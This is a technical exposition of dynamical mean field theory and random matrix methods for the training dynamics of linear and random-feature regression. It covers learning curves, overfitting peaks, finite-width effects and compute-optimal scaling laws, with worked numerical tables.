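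R_h(z) = 1/(z + R_Δ(z)) and R_Δ(z) = 1/(1 + R_h(z)/δ).

Neither equation contains the correlations or the noise level σ², so we can find the responses before we know anything about the error. Eliminating R_Δ leaves a quadratic equation,

(z/δ) R_h² + (z + 1 − 1/δ) R_h − 1 = 0,

with the solution

R_h(z) = (δ/(2z)) [√((z + 1 − 1/δ)² + 4z/δ) − (z + 1 − 1/δ)].

The other root does not approach 1/z at large z, as R_h must, because a weight has had no time to relax after a very recent push.

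R_Δ has an immediate part and a delayed part. An amount added to a residual shows up in it at once, and the weights then move so as to remove it. Separating the two parts turns the equation for the weight error into

dh/dt = u(t) − h(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t−s) h(s) ds,

where the kernel K is positive and starts at K(0) = 1/δ. Without K, a weight error would decay at rate 1, as it does with unlimited data. The kernel slows it down because the other weights partly compensate for the missing weight on the training examples, which weakens the gradient signal that would correct it. With twice as many examples as features (δ = 2), they eventually cancel half of a constant disturbance to the residuals. With half as many examples as features (δ = 1/2), they can fit any disturbance exactly and cancel all of it.

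### The eigenvalues behind the response

For a linear system, the response function carries the same information as the eigenvalues of the matrix that drives it. Here that matrix is the covariance of the training inputs, S = XᵀX/n, where X holds the values x_ik. A kick to the weight errors at time s decays as exp(−S(t−s)), so

R_h(t,s) = (1/D) Tr exp(−S(t−s)) = ∫ ρ(λ) e^(−λ(t−s)) dλ,

where ρ(λ) is the density of the eigenvalues of S. After the Fourier transform this becomes

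R_h(z) = (1/D) Tr (zI + S)⁻¹ = ∫ ρ(λ)/(z + λ) dλ.

The matrix (zI + S)⁻¹ is the resolvent of S, a central object in random matrix theory. The same inverse appears in ridge regression, with z as the ridge parameter.

To recover the density, evaluate R_h(z) at z = −λ with a vanishingly small negative imaginary part, take the imaginary part of the result and divide by π. The square root in the solution becomes imaginary exactly when λ lies between the two edges λ₋ and λ₊, which gives

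ρ(λ) = (δ/(2πλ)) √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)), with λ± = (1 ± 1/√δ)².

When δ is below 1, a further fraction 1 − δ of the eigenvalues is zero. The resulting distribution is the Marchenko-Pastur law, published in 1967, so in this example the cavity argument arrives at a known theorem. Bordelon and Pehlevan omit the factor δ from their density, and the factor 1/δ from the covariance of u in their summary of the closed equations. Bordelon (2026), in *Dynamical Mean Field Theory, Random Matrices and Learning in High Dimensions*, gives both correctly.

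### The learning curve

The excess risk is C_h at equal times. In Fourier space the typical variables are

h(z) = R_h(z)[w∗ + u(z)] and Δ(z) = R_Δ(z)[v(z) + ε/z].

Multiplying each by its value at another frequency z′ and averaging gives two linear equations for the correlations:

C_h(z,z′) = R_h(z)R_h(z′)[1 + C_Δ(z,z′)/δ],

C_Δ(z,z′) = R_Δ(z)R_Δ(z′)[C_h(z,z′) + σ²/(zz′)].

With the shorthand g = R_Δ(z)R_Δ(z′)/δ, their solution is

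C_h(z,z′) = R_h(z)R_h(z′)[1 + gσ²/(zz′)] / [1 − gR_h(z)R_h(z′)].

Transforming both frequencies back to the same time t gives the excess risk. Because S is symmetric, the result simplifies to an average over its eigenvalues:

excess risk(t) = ∫ ρ(λ) [e^(−2λt) + (σ²/(δλ))(1 − e^(−λt))²] dλ.

The first term is the signal that the student has not yet learned, and the second is the label noise that it has fitted. Directions with small eigenvalues are the hardest to learn well, because the student learns them last and the noise it eventually fits along them is proportional to 1/λ. Without label noise, the second term vanishes and the test error can only fall during training.

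Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, obtained the same curve without DMFT. They solved the training equation exactly along each eigenvector of the sample covariance, then averaged over the Marchenko-Pastur law. Their eigenvalues are δ times those used here because they sum over the training examples, while S averages over them. Random matrix theory therefore confirms the DMFT prediction for this simplest model, including its constants.

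### Worked examples

At δ = 2, the eigenvalues lie between 0.086 and 2.91. Because none is zero, the student eventually learns the whole signal. It also fits some of the noise, which leaves a final excess risk of σ²/(δ − 1) = σ², so the population risk is twice the noise floor.

When δ = 1/2, half of the eigenvalues are zero and the others lie between 0.17 and 5.83. The training inputs do not vary along the directions with zero eigenvalues, so the weights never move there. Advani and Saxe call these directions the frozen subspace. They hold a fraction 1 − δ = 1/2 of the signal, which the student never learns. The final excess risk is

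1 − δ + σ²δ/(1 − δ) = 0.5 + σ².

The noise penalty is σ² at both δ = 1/2 and δ = 2, where δ is the number of examples per feature. The factor 1/δ in the noise term is four times larger at δ = 1/2. But at δ = 1/2 only half of the eigenvalues are nonzero, and these are exactly twice as large as those at δ = 2. Each of these differences halves the penalty, so they cancel the factor of four.

The table evaluates the formula for σ² = 0.2, the noise level in Advani and Saxe's simulations.

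| Time t | Unlearned signal, δ = 2 | Fitted noise, δ = 2 | Excess risk, δ = 2 | Unlearned signal, δ = 1/2 | Fitted noise, δ = 1/2 | Excess risk, δ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.032 | 0.300 | 0.565 | 0.064 | 0.630 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.064 | 0.195 | 0.524 | 0.107 | 0.631 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.121 | 0.154 | 0.503 | 0.163 | 0.667 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.700 |

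With unlimited data, every eigenvalue is 1 and only e⁻² = 0.135 of the signal would remain at t = 1. At δ = 2, about twice as much remains, because sampling spreads out the eigenvalues and gradient descent is slow in directions where they are small. The best time to stop is near t = 5 when δ = 2, which lowers the final excess risk by about 23%, and near t = 1.5 when δ = 1/2, which lowers it by about 11%.

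The worst case is δ = 1, between these two. The lower edge λ₋ is then zero, so eigenvalues can be arbitrarily small. At late times the unlearned signal falls only as 0.40/√t, while the fitted noise grows as 0.66σ²√t, so the error increases without limit if training continues. With r = 1/t, this growth matches the r^(-1/2) divergence of ridge regression at its interpolation peak.

DMFT also separates bias from variance. Bordelon and Pehlevan consider averaging the weights of several students trained on independent datasets. Each student has its own random force u, so the average force shrinks as the number of students grows, leaving only the bias. The bias equals R_h(t,0)², which ends at (1 − δ)² = 0.25 for δ = 1/2. Averaging many students would halve the unlearned signal, from 0.5 to 0.25, and remove the noise penalty. These final values agree with the replica formula of the previous section.

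### Comparison with simulations

Bordelon and Pehlevan simulated gradient flow with 1,000 features at several values of δ and compared the response function, eigenvalue density and test error over time with the DMFT predictions. The predicted and measured curves overlap. As the theory predicts, the measured response settles at 1 − δ when δ is below 1 and decays exponentially, at a rate set by the smallest eigenvalue, when δ is above 1. They show the match in plots and do not report the size of the remaining discrepancy.

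Advani and Saxe ran 20 trials with 300 features at δ = 1/2, 1 and 2, and plotted a band of two standard deviations around the measured errors, which gives some idea of how much the errors vary between datasets. The predicted training and test errors match the simulations closely at all three ratios, including δ = 1, where small eigenvalues make the error most sensitive to the particular dataset.

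These tests use Gaussian inputs with equal variances, as the derivation assumes. They confirm that 300 to 1,000 features are enough for the infinite-size limit to be accurate, but they are not evidence about other kinds of data.

### The path-integral derivation

Physicists also derive the closed equations by a more systematic route, the path integral. Divide time into small steps. For a given dataset and starting point, the training equation allows only one trajectory. Now integrate over all conceivable trajectories, with a weight that is concentrated entirely on the allowed one. The result is

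Z = 1

for every dataset, because the weight is a normalized probability distribution.

The dynamical partition function Z equals 1 for every dataset, so we can average Z itself over datasets without using replicas. The static partition function varies with the dataset, so the static calculation requires averaging ln Z, which is what replicas are for.

The calculation then proceeds as follows.

1. Write the constraint at each time step as an integral over an auxiliary variable, ĥ for the weight errors and Δ̂ for the residuals. The data matrix X now appears linearly in an exponent.
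2. Average over the Gaussian entries of X. The result depends on the trajectories only through C_h, C_Δ and the averages of products such as h(t)ĥ(s), which turn out to be the response functions.
3. Change variables from the trajectories to these functions. The integrand takes the form exp(−D𝒮), where 𝒮 depends on the correlations and responses but not on D.
4. For large D, a stationary point of 𝒮 dominates the integral. The conditions for a stationary point are the closed equations of the cavity method.

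Step 4 treats an integral over continuous trajectories like an ordinary integral, although it is a formal object. Bordelon and Pehlevan point out that finding the stationary point for a finite number of time steps, and then shrinking the steps, avoids part of this difficulty and gives the same equations. Expanding around the stationary point also gives an estimate of the finite-size error. The correlation and response functions fluctuate by about 1/√D between datasets, and their averages shift by about 1/D.

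The order of limits also matters in DMFT, though in a different way than in the replica calculation. DMFT takes D to infinity at a fixed time and only then considers late times. Bordelon explains that in some spin glasses, the system never reaches equilibrium in this order, so the late-time predictions differ from the equilibrium ones. In linear regression with δ above or below 1, the nonzero eigenvalues stay away from zero as D grows. Training therefore converges in a time that does not depend on D, and both orders give the same final error. At δ = 1, the nonzero eigenvalues come arbitrarily close to zero as D grows, and the order matters.

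### Features of unequal strength

The derivation extends to features with different eigenvalues λ_k, now measured on the original clock of gradient flow. Each mode gets its own typical variable and its own response H_k:

H_k(z) = 1/(z + λ_k R_Δ(z)), R_Δ(z) = 1/(1 + (1/n) Σ_k λ_k H_k(z)).

Define κ(z) = z/R_Δ(z). The two equations then combine into

κ = z + (κ/n) Σ_k λ_k/(λ_k + κ),

which is the replica method's equation for the effective ridge, with z in the place of r. The replica method solves this equation once, for the ridge that the student actually uses. DMFT solves it at every frequency to reconstruct the course of training in time. Late times correspond to z near zero, where the equation becomes the one for a student without a ridge. The final test error from DMFT is then exactly the replica prediction (bias + σ²)/(1 − γ′).

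For spectra such as λ_k = k^(-α) with infinitely many modes, the total variance is finite, so a few strong modes carry much of it and the averages over features no longer run over many equivalent terms. Bordelon and Pehlevan note that DMFT is then not exact in any fixed problem, but becomes more accurate as n increases.

Some spectra reduce to a sequence of problems with equal features. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, many common kernels have about d^j equal eigenvalues, of order d^(-j), for the polynomials of each degree j. When n is of order d^j, the student has learned all the lower degrees and is learning degree j much as in the examples above, with an overfitting peak when n is close to the number of modes of that degree. It cannot yet learn the higher degrees, so their part of the signal acts as additional label noise. Their many weak features act as an additional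 ridge, which lowers the peak. As n grows, the learning curve goes through such a stage for each degree in turn, which probably explains the several peaks that Misiakiewicz and Saeed found in their simulations on the sphere.

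## What changes when the student has finite width?

In the previous section, the student had one weight for each of the teacher's features. A student of finite width receives only M random mixtures of those features, so the training equations contain a second random matrix, the projection A, in addition to the data. Bordelon and colleagues average over both matrices at once, and their equations give the error as a function of training time, number of samples and width.

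### A product of two random matrices

Let the entries of A be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and divide the mixtures by √M so that their size does not depend on the width. The student's effective weights are then w = Aᵀv/√M. Under gradient flow, the weight error h = w∗ − w obeys

dh/dt = −(AᵀA/M) (1/n)Xᵀ(Xh + ε).

Without label noise this is dh/dt = −Qh, where

Q = (AᵀA/M)(XᵀX/n).

The factor XᵀX/n turns the weight error into a gradient on the training examples. The factor AᵀA/M keeps the part of that gradient that the student can follow by changing its M parameters. With unlimited width, AᵀA/M is the identity matrix and the equation reduces to the one in the previous section. With unlimited data, XᵀX/n is Λ, the diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues λ_k. If M or n is smaller than D, part of the weight error never changes.

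### Four steps around the loop

A and X each appear twice in Q. To separate them, as the residuals did in the previous section, Bordelon and colleagues break the product into a chain of vectors:

Δ = Xh + ε, g = XᵀΔ/n, q = Ag, p = Aᵀq/M, dh/dt = −p.

Δ holds the n training residuals, and g is the gradient they produce in the teacher's D features. The vector q is the same gradient expressed in the student's M parameters, and p maps changes in those parameters back into the teacher's features.

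The cavity argument of the previous section, with a new student parameter added as well as a new feature and a new example, gives one equation for each typical variable:

Δ(t) = u_Δ(t) + ε − (1/n) ∫₀ᵗ K(t,s) Δ(s) ds,

g_k(t) = u_g,k(t) + λ_k ∫₀ᵗ R_Δ(t,s) h_k(s) ds,

q(t) = u_q(t) − (1/M) ∫₀ᵗ J(t,s) q(s) ds,

p_k(t) = u_p,k(t) + ∫₀ᵗ R_q(t,s) g_k(s) ds.

The u terms are Gaussian. The first integral is the familiar memory term for a training example, where K(t,s)/n is the effect on the example's prediction at time t per unit of residual at time s. J plays the same role for a student parameter, whose past motion has changed the gradient it now receives. R_Δ and R_q are the response functions of Δ and q.

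The variance of u_g,k is proportional to C_Δ/n and the variance of u_p,k is proportional to C_q/M, so the randomness from the data shrinks as n grows and the randomness from the projection shrinks as M grows. Bordelon and colleagues obtain equations of the same form in the proportional limit and, as an approximation, for infinitely many features when n and M are large.

### The response equations and the transfer function

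After a Fourier transform, with z again standing for iω, the response functions depend only on the spectrum, n and M:

R_Δ = 1 − s₁/n and R_q = 1 − s₁/M,

where s₁ = Σ_k λ_k/(λ_k + κ) and κ = z/(R_ΔR_q).

Here s₁ is roughly the number of modes that the student can learn in a time 1/z. R_Δ is the share of a disturbance to the residuals that the student cannot absorb by adjusting its weights, and it shrinks as the number of learned modes approaches the number of examples. R_q likewise shrinks as the number of learned modes approaches the number of the student's parameters. These equations make κ equal to the effective ridge that the replica method gives for a student of finite width, with z in place of r.

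The transfer function H_k(t) is the average fraction of the teacher's weight on mode k that the student still lacks at time t. Its transform is

H_k(z) = 1/(z + λ_kR_ΔR_q).

With unlimited data and width, both responses equal 1 and H_k(t) = exp(−λ_kt). With finite data or width, the student learns each mode at a spread of rates instead of the single rate λ_k, and part of the mode may have rate zero and never be learned.

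A very narrow student shows the effect clearly. Suppose all features have equal strength, data are unlimited and M = D/10. In the time units of the previous section, where a student without a projection has H(t) = e^(−t), the narrow student has approximately

H(t) = 0.9 + 0.1e^(−10t).

Both curves start with the same slope. The narrow student quickly learns the tenth of the teacher that it can reach and then stops.

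At the end of training z goes to zero. If the spectrum has more modes than the student has examples or parameters, κ stays positive, so one of the responses must vanish. It is the one belonging to the scarcer resource, which gives s₁ = min(n, M) and

H_k(∞) = κ/(λ_k + κ).

Data and width therefore limit the average student in the same way. With λ_k = k^(-2), a student with 10 parameters and unlimited data learns the same fraction of each weight as the infinitely wide student with 10 examples in the earlier worked example.

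### Reading the loss

The transfer function gives the bias, Σ_k λ_k(w∗_k)²H_k(t)². The full error also includes the scatter between students, which requires the correlation functions. At each pair of frequencies z and z′ they satisfy four linear equations, in which a prime marks a quantity evaluated at z′:

C_h = Σ_k λ_kH_kH_k′ [(w∗_k)² + C_q/M + λ_kR_qR_q′C_Δ/n],

C_Δ = R_ΔR_Δ′ [C_h + σ²/(zz′)],

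C_g = Σ_k H_kH_k′ [λ_k²R_ΔR_Δ′((w∗_k)² + C_q/M) + zz′λ_kC_Δ/n],

C_q = R_qR_q′C_g.

The bracket in the equation for C_h contains the teacher's signal, the noise from the random projection and the noise from the random dataset. Solving the equations and transforming both frequencies back to the same time t gives the population risk, C_h(t,t) + σ², and the training error, C_Δ(t,t).

The loss is quadratic in the weight error, so it contains the evolution matrix exp(−Qt) twice, and the calculation therefore needs two frequencies. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues, 2025) recovers the same losses with random matrix theory by averaging a product of two resolvents. This checks the algebra by another method, although three of the five authors also wrote the 2024 paper.

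For equal features without label noise, the excess risk ends at (1 − M/D)/(1 − M/n) if M < n and M < D, and at (1 − n/D)/(1 − n/M) if n < M and n < D. The table gives these values for n = D/2, where the excess risk before training is 1. The last column gives the excess risk after averaging the predictions of infinitely many students that share the dataset but have different projections.

| M/D | Final training error | Final excess risk | Excess risk of the averaged students |
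|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.656 | 1.167 | 0.790 |
| 1/4 | 0.375 | 1.5 | 0.643 |
| 1/2 | 0 | infinite | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two narrowest students end up with a larger error than they had before training, even though every label is correct.

### Early and late corrections

Finite width and finite data barely matter at the start. The averages of AᵀA/M and XᵀX/n are exactly the identity matrix and Λ, so the average student sets off at the same speed as one with unlimited resources. The difference appears at second order in time:

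H_k(t) ≈ exp(−λ_kt) + ½cλ_kt²(1/M + 1/n), where c = Σ_k λ_k.

The variance is also of order 1/M and 1/n at this stage. Therefore, doubling the width halves the gap to the infinitely wide student for any task.

This holds while s₁ is much smaller than both M and n, that is, while the student has learned few modes compared with its number of parameters and examples. For λ_k = k^(-2), s₁ is about (π/2)√t. With n = M = 100, each response function differs from 1 by about 10% at t = 40. At t = 4,000, s₁ would be about 100, so the expansion fails.

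After that, the error depends on how much of the target lies in modes that the student cannot learn, so the exponent depends on the task. In simulations with α = 1.25 and β = 1.5, Bordelon and colleagues found that the gap between the loss and its infinite-width value shrank as 1/M early in training, while the final loss fell as M^(-0.5). Doubling the width thus reduces the final loss by only about 29%. The same change in exponent occurs when n varies instead of M.

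The model was designed partly to explain this pattern, which earlier experiments had found in neural networks. The pattern appears in the linear model without feature learning, so feature learning is not necessary for it. The cause may still be different in networks whose features change during training.

### How training and test error separate

The equation for Δ(t) also gives the gap between the two errors. Since u_Δ + ε is the error on a fresh example, moving the memory term to the other side and squaring gives

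population risk − training error = (2/n) ∫₀ᵗ K(t,s)C_Δ(t,s) ds + (1/n²) ∫₀ᵗ∫₀ᵗ K(t,s)K(t,s′)C_Δ(s,s′) ds ds′.

K(t,s) is close to c = Σ_k λ_k when t and s are both small, so the gap is initially about 2ct/n times the initial training error. For λ_k = k^(-2) and n = 100, it is about 0.3% of that error at t = 0.1. The gap grows because the student keeps training on the same examples. One-pass SGD never reuses an example, so the K term is absent and the average loss on a fresh batch equals the population risk.

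Late in training, the student's behaviour depends on whether it can fit the whole dataset. If M is smaller than n, R_Δ ends at 1 − M/n, so the final training error is (1 − M/n)² times the test error, or one quarter of it when M = n/2. If M is larger than n, the training error falls to zero exponentially while the test error levels off. Bordelon and colleagues saw both outcomes in simulations with 128 examples and various widths. Wider students trained faster, but their test error eventually reached a level set by the data.

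They also trained transformers of different widths on Wikipedia text. Wider models always did better when trained on 100 million tokens without repetition, but they could overfit and do worse when trained repeatedly on only 5 million. The linear model reproduces this pattern qualitatively, although transformers are not linear.

### One large student or several small ones

Averaging the predictions of several students with different projections removes the noise from A, just as averaging over datasets removes the noise from the data, and leaves the transfer functions unchanged. An ensemble of E students with unlimited data has excess risk

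B(M,t) + V(M,t)/E,

where B is the bias and V the variance of one student.

For the same number of training steps, E students of width M take about as much computation as one student of width EM. The larger student has a smaller bias B and a smaller variance V, which falls roughly in proportion to 1/M. Bordelon and colleagues conclude that, for equal computation, the larger student performs better than the ensemble whenever neither B nor M·V increases with the width.

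In the worked example with α = β = 2, widening one student reduces excess risk more than averaging several narrow ones. With unlimited data and no label noise, one fully trained student of width 10 has an excess risk of 0.224, of which 0.118 is bias. Averaging four such students lowers the risk to 0.144, while one student of width 40 has a risk of 0.060. Even averaging infinitely many students of width 10 lowers it only to 0.118, about the same as one student of width 20 (0.117).

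With limited data the answer can change. Once M exceeds n, the final value of κ no longer depends on M, so the average student has the same final bias at every width above n. A large enough ensemble then matches the infinitely wide student (last column of the table). At n = D/2, two students of width D/4 reach an excess risk of about 1.07, while the error of a single student of width D/2 grows without limit. In that case the condition on B and V fails.

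### Why the eigenvalues do not determine the loss

Q is a product of two symmetric matrices but is not itself symmetric. Its eigenvalues are still real and nonnegative, because the nonzero ones equal those of A(XᵀX/n)Aᵀ/M, the symmetric matrix that drives the student's parameters. Even so, the error can grow, because Q is non-normal, meaning its eigenvectors are not at right angles to each other. Large components along two nearly parallel eigenvectors can cancel at the start. When one of them decays, the other remains, and the total error grows.

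A student with one parameter and one training example can show this. Let the teacher's weights be (0, 1) and the training input (0.1, 1), so the label is 1. Suppose the student receives only the first feature. The label comes entirely from the second feature, but the student can still fit it by raising its weight to 10, since its input is 0.1. The eigenvalues of Q are 0.01 and 0. As the weight grows from 0 to 10, the training error falls steadily from 1 to 0, while the excess risk on new inputs with independent features of unit variance rises from 1 to 10² + 1 = 101.

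With unlimited data, the loss never rises, because its rate of change is −2|AΛh|²/M. Bordelon and Pehlevan say that unlimited width also guarantees this. Without label noise, that is true when the feature eigenvalues are all equal, but not in general, because ΛXᵀX/n is not symmetric when the eigenvalues differ.

They also compare two systems whose matrices have identical eigenvalues. Both are built from two random projections that keep fractions a and b of all directions, with b smaller than a. One system evolves under the product of the projections and the other under a symmetric version of it. Their response functions are the same, and only the correlation function distinguishes them. Starting from a squared error of 1, the symmetric system ends at 1 − b, while the other ends at (a − b) + a(1 − a)/(a − b). For a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the final errors are 0.6 and 2.6.

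### The rise at M = n

When the number of parameters equals the number of examples, the two response functions are equal, so each is √(z/κ). This square root produces growth with the square root of time.

Bordelon and Pehlevan work it out for equal features without label noise. Write δ = n/D and ν = M/D. The four correlation equations then reduce to

C_h = HH′/(1 − Γ),

Γ = (1 − zH)(1 − z′H′)[1/ν + 1/δ − 1/(νδ) + (zH + z′H′)/(νδ)].

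If ν = δ < 1, zH tends to 1 − δ and Γ tends to 1 at low frequency. The denominator then vanishes in proportion to √z + √z′, so the excess risk grows over time as t^(1/2). For M = n = D/2, the growth is about 0.33√t. The bias tends to (1 − δ)² = 0.25, so the growth comes entirely from variance, and averaging over many projections removes it.

The result depends on several conditions:

- M and n must be equal and smaller than D. If both are larger than D, the student can represent the teacher and has enough clean examples to identify it, so the error goes to zero.
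- The system must become infinitely large before training becomes infinitely long, as for the student without a projection at n = D. At finite size the error levels off once training has lasted much longer than the inverse of the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Q.
- Training must continue without a ridge or early stopping. In Bordelon and colleagues' calculation for equal features and n = 0.8D, the loss at late times peaks as the width varies, but stopping each student at its best time removes the peak.

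The simulations of Bordelon and Pehlevan at several values of δ follow the predicted √t curve.

Bordelon states the same growth in his 2026 lecture notes for features of unequal strength, without listing these conditions. The extension is probably correct when the spectrum has more than n modes, because the response functions contain the same square root for any such spectrum. It also matches the replica formula's interpolation peak with r = 1/t.

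## Which power laws does the theory predict for data, width and training steps?

Away from the peak at M = n, the learning curves for power-law spectra depend mainly on one number, the effective number of modes k* that the student has learned. With λ_k = k^(-α) and λ_k(w∗_k)² = k^(-β), the modes beyond k* carry

Σ_{k>k*} k^(-β) ≈ k*^(-(β−1))/(β−1)

of the label's variance. For all but very easy targets, this remainder sets the size of the error. The power laws therefore follow from how fast k* grows with training time, data and width.

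### How many modes each resource allows

Suppose first that data and width are unlimited. By time t the student has learned the modes with eigenvalues above about 1/t, which gives k* ≈ t^(1/α) and an error of about t^(-(β−1)/α). Replacing the sum over modes with an integral gives the constant too:

excess risk(t) ≈ (1/α) Γ((β−1)/α) (2t)^(-(β−1)/α),

where Γ is the gamma function.

For a fully trained student with unlimited width and n noise-free examples, the replica method predicts that k* is proportional to n and that the error falls as n^(-(β−1)). The width M enters the equation for the effective ridge κ in the same way as n, so with unlimited data k* is proportional to M and the error falls as M^(-(β−1)).

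If all three resources are finite, the scarcest one is the bottleneck:

k* ≈ min(t^(1/α), n, M), up to constants.

Bordelon and colleagues give these exponents as (β−1)/α in time and min(β−1, 2α) in both n and M. The 2α matters only for very easy targets, where β−1 > 2α.

Training time has a smaller exponent than data or width because weaker modes take longer to learn. Each additional example or parameter lets the student learn roughly one more mode, however weak, but learning mode k takes a time of order k^α. With α = 1.25, mode 100 takes about 300 times as long as mode 1. In one-pass SGD with a fixed step size, t is proportional to n, so training time limits the error before the amount of data does. The error then falls only as n^(-(β−1)/α), even if the student is wide enough that width is not a limit.

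### A worked example

The main simulations of Bordelon and colleagues use α = 1.25 and β = 1.5, for which the predicted exponents are 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 in time and 0.5 in samples and width. The table gives the values of the formulas from the earlier sections for this case, with clean labels and only one resource limited at a time. The excess risk before training is 2.61.

| Limited resource | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Exponent between 100 and 1,000 |
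|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time t | 0.535 | 0.213 | 0.085 | 0.40 |
| Samples n | 1.20 | 0.407 | 0.130 | 0.50 |
| Width M | 1.43 | 0.529 | 0.172 | 0.49 |

The rows have different units, so the table does not show that a unit of time reduces the error more than an example does. The exponent in time is already accurate at t = 10. The exponents in n and M converge more slowly, and between 10 and 100 they are 0.47 for n and 0.43 for M. Fitting a power law to small students would therefore underestimate the width exponent by more than a tenth.

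The error falls with the same exponent in the number of samples and in width, but the constants differ. For large sizes, the width-limited error is 1/(α + 1 − β) times the data-limited error at M = n, provided that β is below α + 1. This ratio is 4/3 in this example and 1 when β = α, where the target has equal weight on all modes. Zhang (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory*, found a more general symmetry for that target. Without label noise, exchanging the number of samples and the number of parameters leaves the average test error unchanged at every value of the ridge. Label noise breaks the symmetry because it enters through the samples and has no counterpart in the projection.

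### What label noise does to the exponent in n

Without a ridge or early stopping, label noise keeps the error above a fixed level, as the worked example of the replica method showed. Each learned mode adds about σ²/n to the error, so the noise term is of order σ²k*/n, which does not shrink when k* grows in proportion to n.

The remedy is to learn fewer modes. The unlearned signal k*^(-(β−1)) equals the noise k*/n when k* ≈ n^(1/β), which gives an excess risk of about n^(-(β−1)/β). With β = 1.5, the exponent drops from 0.5 to 1/3. Defilippis and colleagues derived this optimum from their formula for random features, with a ridge of about n^(-α/β). They also found that, for β up to α + 1, a student can reach it with a width of order n^(1/β), which matches the number of modes it should learn. With β = 1.5, this width is n^(2/3), or about 10,000 parameters for a million examples, ignoring the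 constant.

For easier targets, with β between α + 1 and 2α + 1, the required width is n^(1−α/β). This is smaller than the width that Rudi and Rosasco proved sufficient in 2017. For example, when α = 2 and β = 4, the required width is n^0.5, compared with n^0.625 in their result.

### Dividing compute between width and steps

For a fixed number of examples per step, the compute needed for a training step is proportional to the number of parameters, M. If data are plentiful, the total compute for t steps is therefore C = M·t, up to a constant. For a fixed C, a wider student can learn more modes but trains for fewer steps.

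The best division makes the two limits on k* equal. A student that trains much longer than t = M^α has already learned all the modes that its width allows. If it stops much earlier, most of its parameters contribute little. Setting t = M^α gives C = M^(1+α), and so

M ∝ C^(1/(1+α)), t ∝ C^(α/(1+α)), error ∝ C^(-(β−1)/(1+α)).

Bordelon and colleagues obtain the same rule by writing the loss as the sum t^(-a) + M^(-b) and minimizing it at fixed M·t, which gives an error exponent of ab/(a+b) for any a and b. Their appendix mistakenly gives t the same exponent as M, but the main text is correct.

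In the example, the width M grows as C^0.44, the training time t grows as C^0.56, and the error falls as C^(-0.22). Halving the error requires 4 times the width and 5.7 times the training time, which is 23 times the compute. Scaling width and time equally would require 32 times the compute, because the error would then fall only as C^(-0.2). If the student reuses its data, the number of examples should grow in proportion to the width, so here by a factor of 4.

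The faster the spectrum decays, the more of the extra compute should go into training time. As α approaches 1, the rule approaches an equal split. Bordelon and colleagues cite measurements consistent with this, in which the best split is only slightly uneven for language models but much more uneven for simple fully connected networks on images. The agreement is only qualitative, because nobody had measured α and β for those language models.

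### Simulations and the test on images

The simulations in the previous section confirm the exponent of 0.5 in width and in samples. When both are large, the loss follows the predicted power law in training time until it reaches the level set by whichever is scarcer.

To test the compute rule, Bordelon and colleagues trained students of widths from 32 to 1,024 and recorded the lowest loss that any width reached at each value of M·t. This lower envelope follows the predicted slope. When they repeated the experiment with a different α and the same β, the final loss at each width kept the same exponent and the slope of the envelope changed, both as predicted.

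*4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studies the same student under one-pass SGD with clean labels. In one example of the trade-off between width and steps, the best width for a budget of 10 million operations is about 6,400 parameters. A student with 1,600 parameters has enough steps but too little capacity, and one with 51,200 can take too few steps.

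Bordelon and colleagues also tested the rule on CIFAR-5M, a set of several million images in the style of CIFAR10. The task was the earlier one of separating animate from inanimate objects, now with residual networks of several widths. They first linearized each network around its random starting weights, which turns it into a linear student with fixed features. The exponents given earlier for these features, α ≈ 2.0 and β ≈ 1.15, predict an error that falls as

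C^(-0.15/3) = C^(-0.05).

The linearized networks followed this prediction closely. This is a meaningful test because the exponents come from the features and labels, not from the learning curves. The theory predicts that halving the error takes about a million times as much compute.

Networks trained in the ordinary way, with features that change during training, did much better, and their loss fell with a clearly larger exponent over 64 passes through the data. When the features were recomputed at the end of training, their spectrum had become flatter, with α near 1.4, and the strongest mode explained more of the task than before. The loss still fell faster than the exponents of these final features predict, probably because the features kept improving throughout training.

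The linear theory therefore gave the right exponent for the linearized network but the wrong one for the network a practitioner would train. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) made the projection trainable, which nearly doubles the time exponent for the hardest targets. On CIFAR-5M, this larger exponent described only the first part of training, and the networks later improved even faster.

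### Is there a ceiling for very easy targets?

The error so far has come from the unlearned modes, but the average student also slightly underfits the strongest modes, as the replica section explained. When β is above 2α + 1, this underfitting dominates, and the error is of order κ², or k*^(-2α), however easy the target is. The published exponent is therefore min(β−1, 2α). The exponent for training time has no such cap, because the error on a strong mode decays exponentially with time.

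The argument is correct for data but not for width. Bordelon and colleagues obtain the exponent in M by summing λ_k(w∗_k)²H_k(∞)², which is the squared error of the average student, or equivalently of an ensemble of infinitely many students with different projections. A single student has a larger error and, for easy targets, a different exponent.

The correct sum follows from a short argument. A student that has trained to the end on unlimited data makes the best possible prediction from its M features. Its remaining error h·x is then uncorrelated with all of those features, and hence with its own prediction w·x. Since h = w∗ − w, the excess risk is

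E[(h·x)²] = E[(w∗·x)(h·x)] = Σ_k λ_k w∗_k h_k.

The weight error h now appears once instead of twice. Its average is κ/(λ_k + κ) times w∗_k, so the average excess risk is

Σ_k λ_k(w∗_k)² κ/(λ_k + κ), with κ proportional to M^(-α).

This is the approximation error that the replica method gave for unlimited data. For an easy target it is proportional to κ, not κ², so the exponent in M is at most α.

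### A target on one mode

We can check this without the replica method or DMFT. Let the teacher use only the strongest feature, so that the label is x₁, with variance 1. The student receives

z = a₁x₁ + Σ_{k>1} a_k x_k,

where a_k is column k of the projection A. The student has to recover x₁ from M readings that the other features contaminate. Let B = Σ_{k>1} λ_k a_k a_kᵀ be the covariance of the contamination. The Schur complement, a standard identity for the variance that remains after the best linear prediction, gives the error exactly:

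excess risk = 1/(1 + a₁ᵀB⁻¹a₁).

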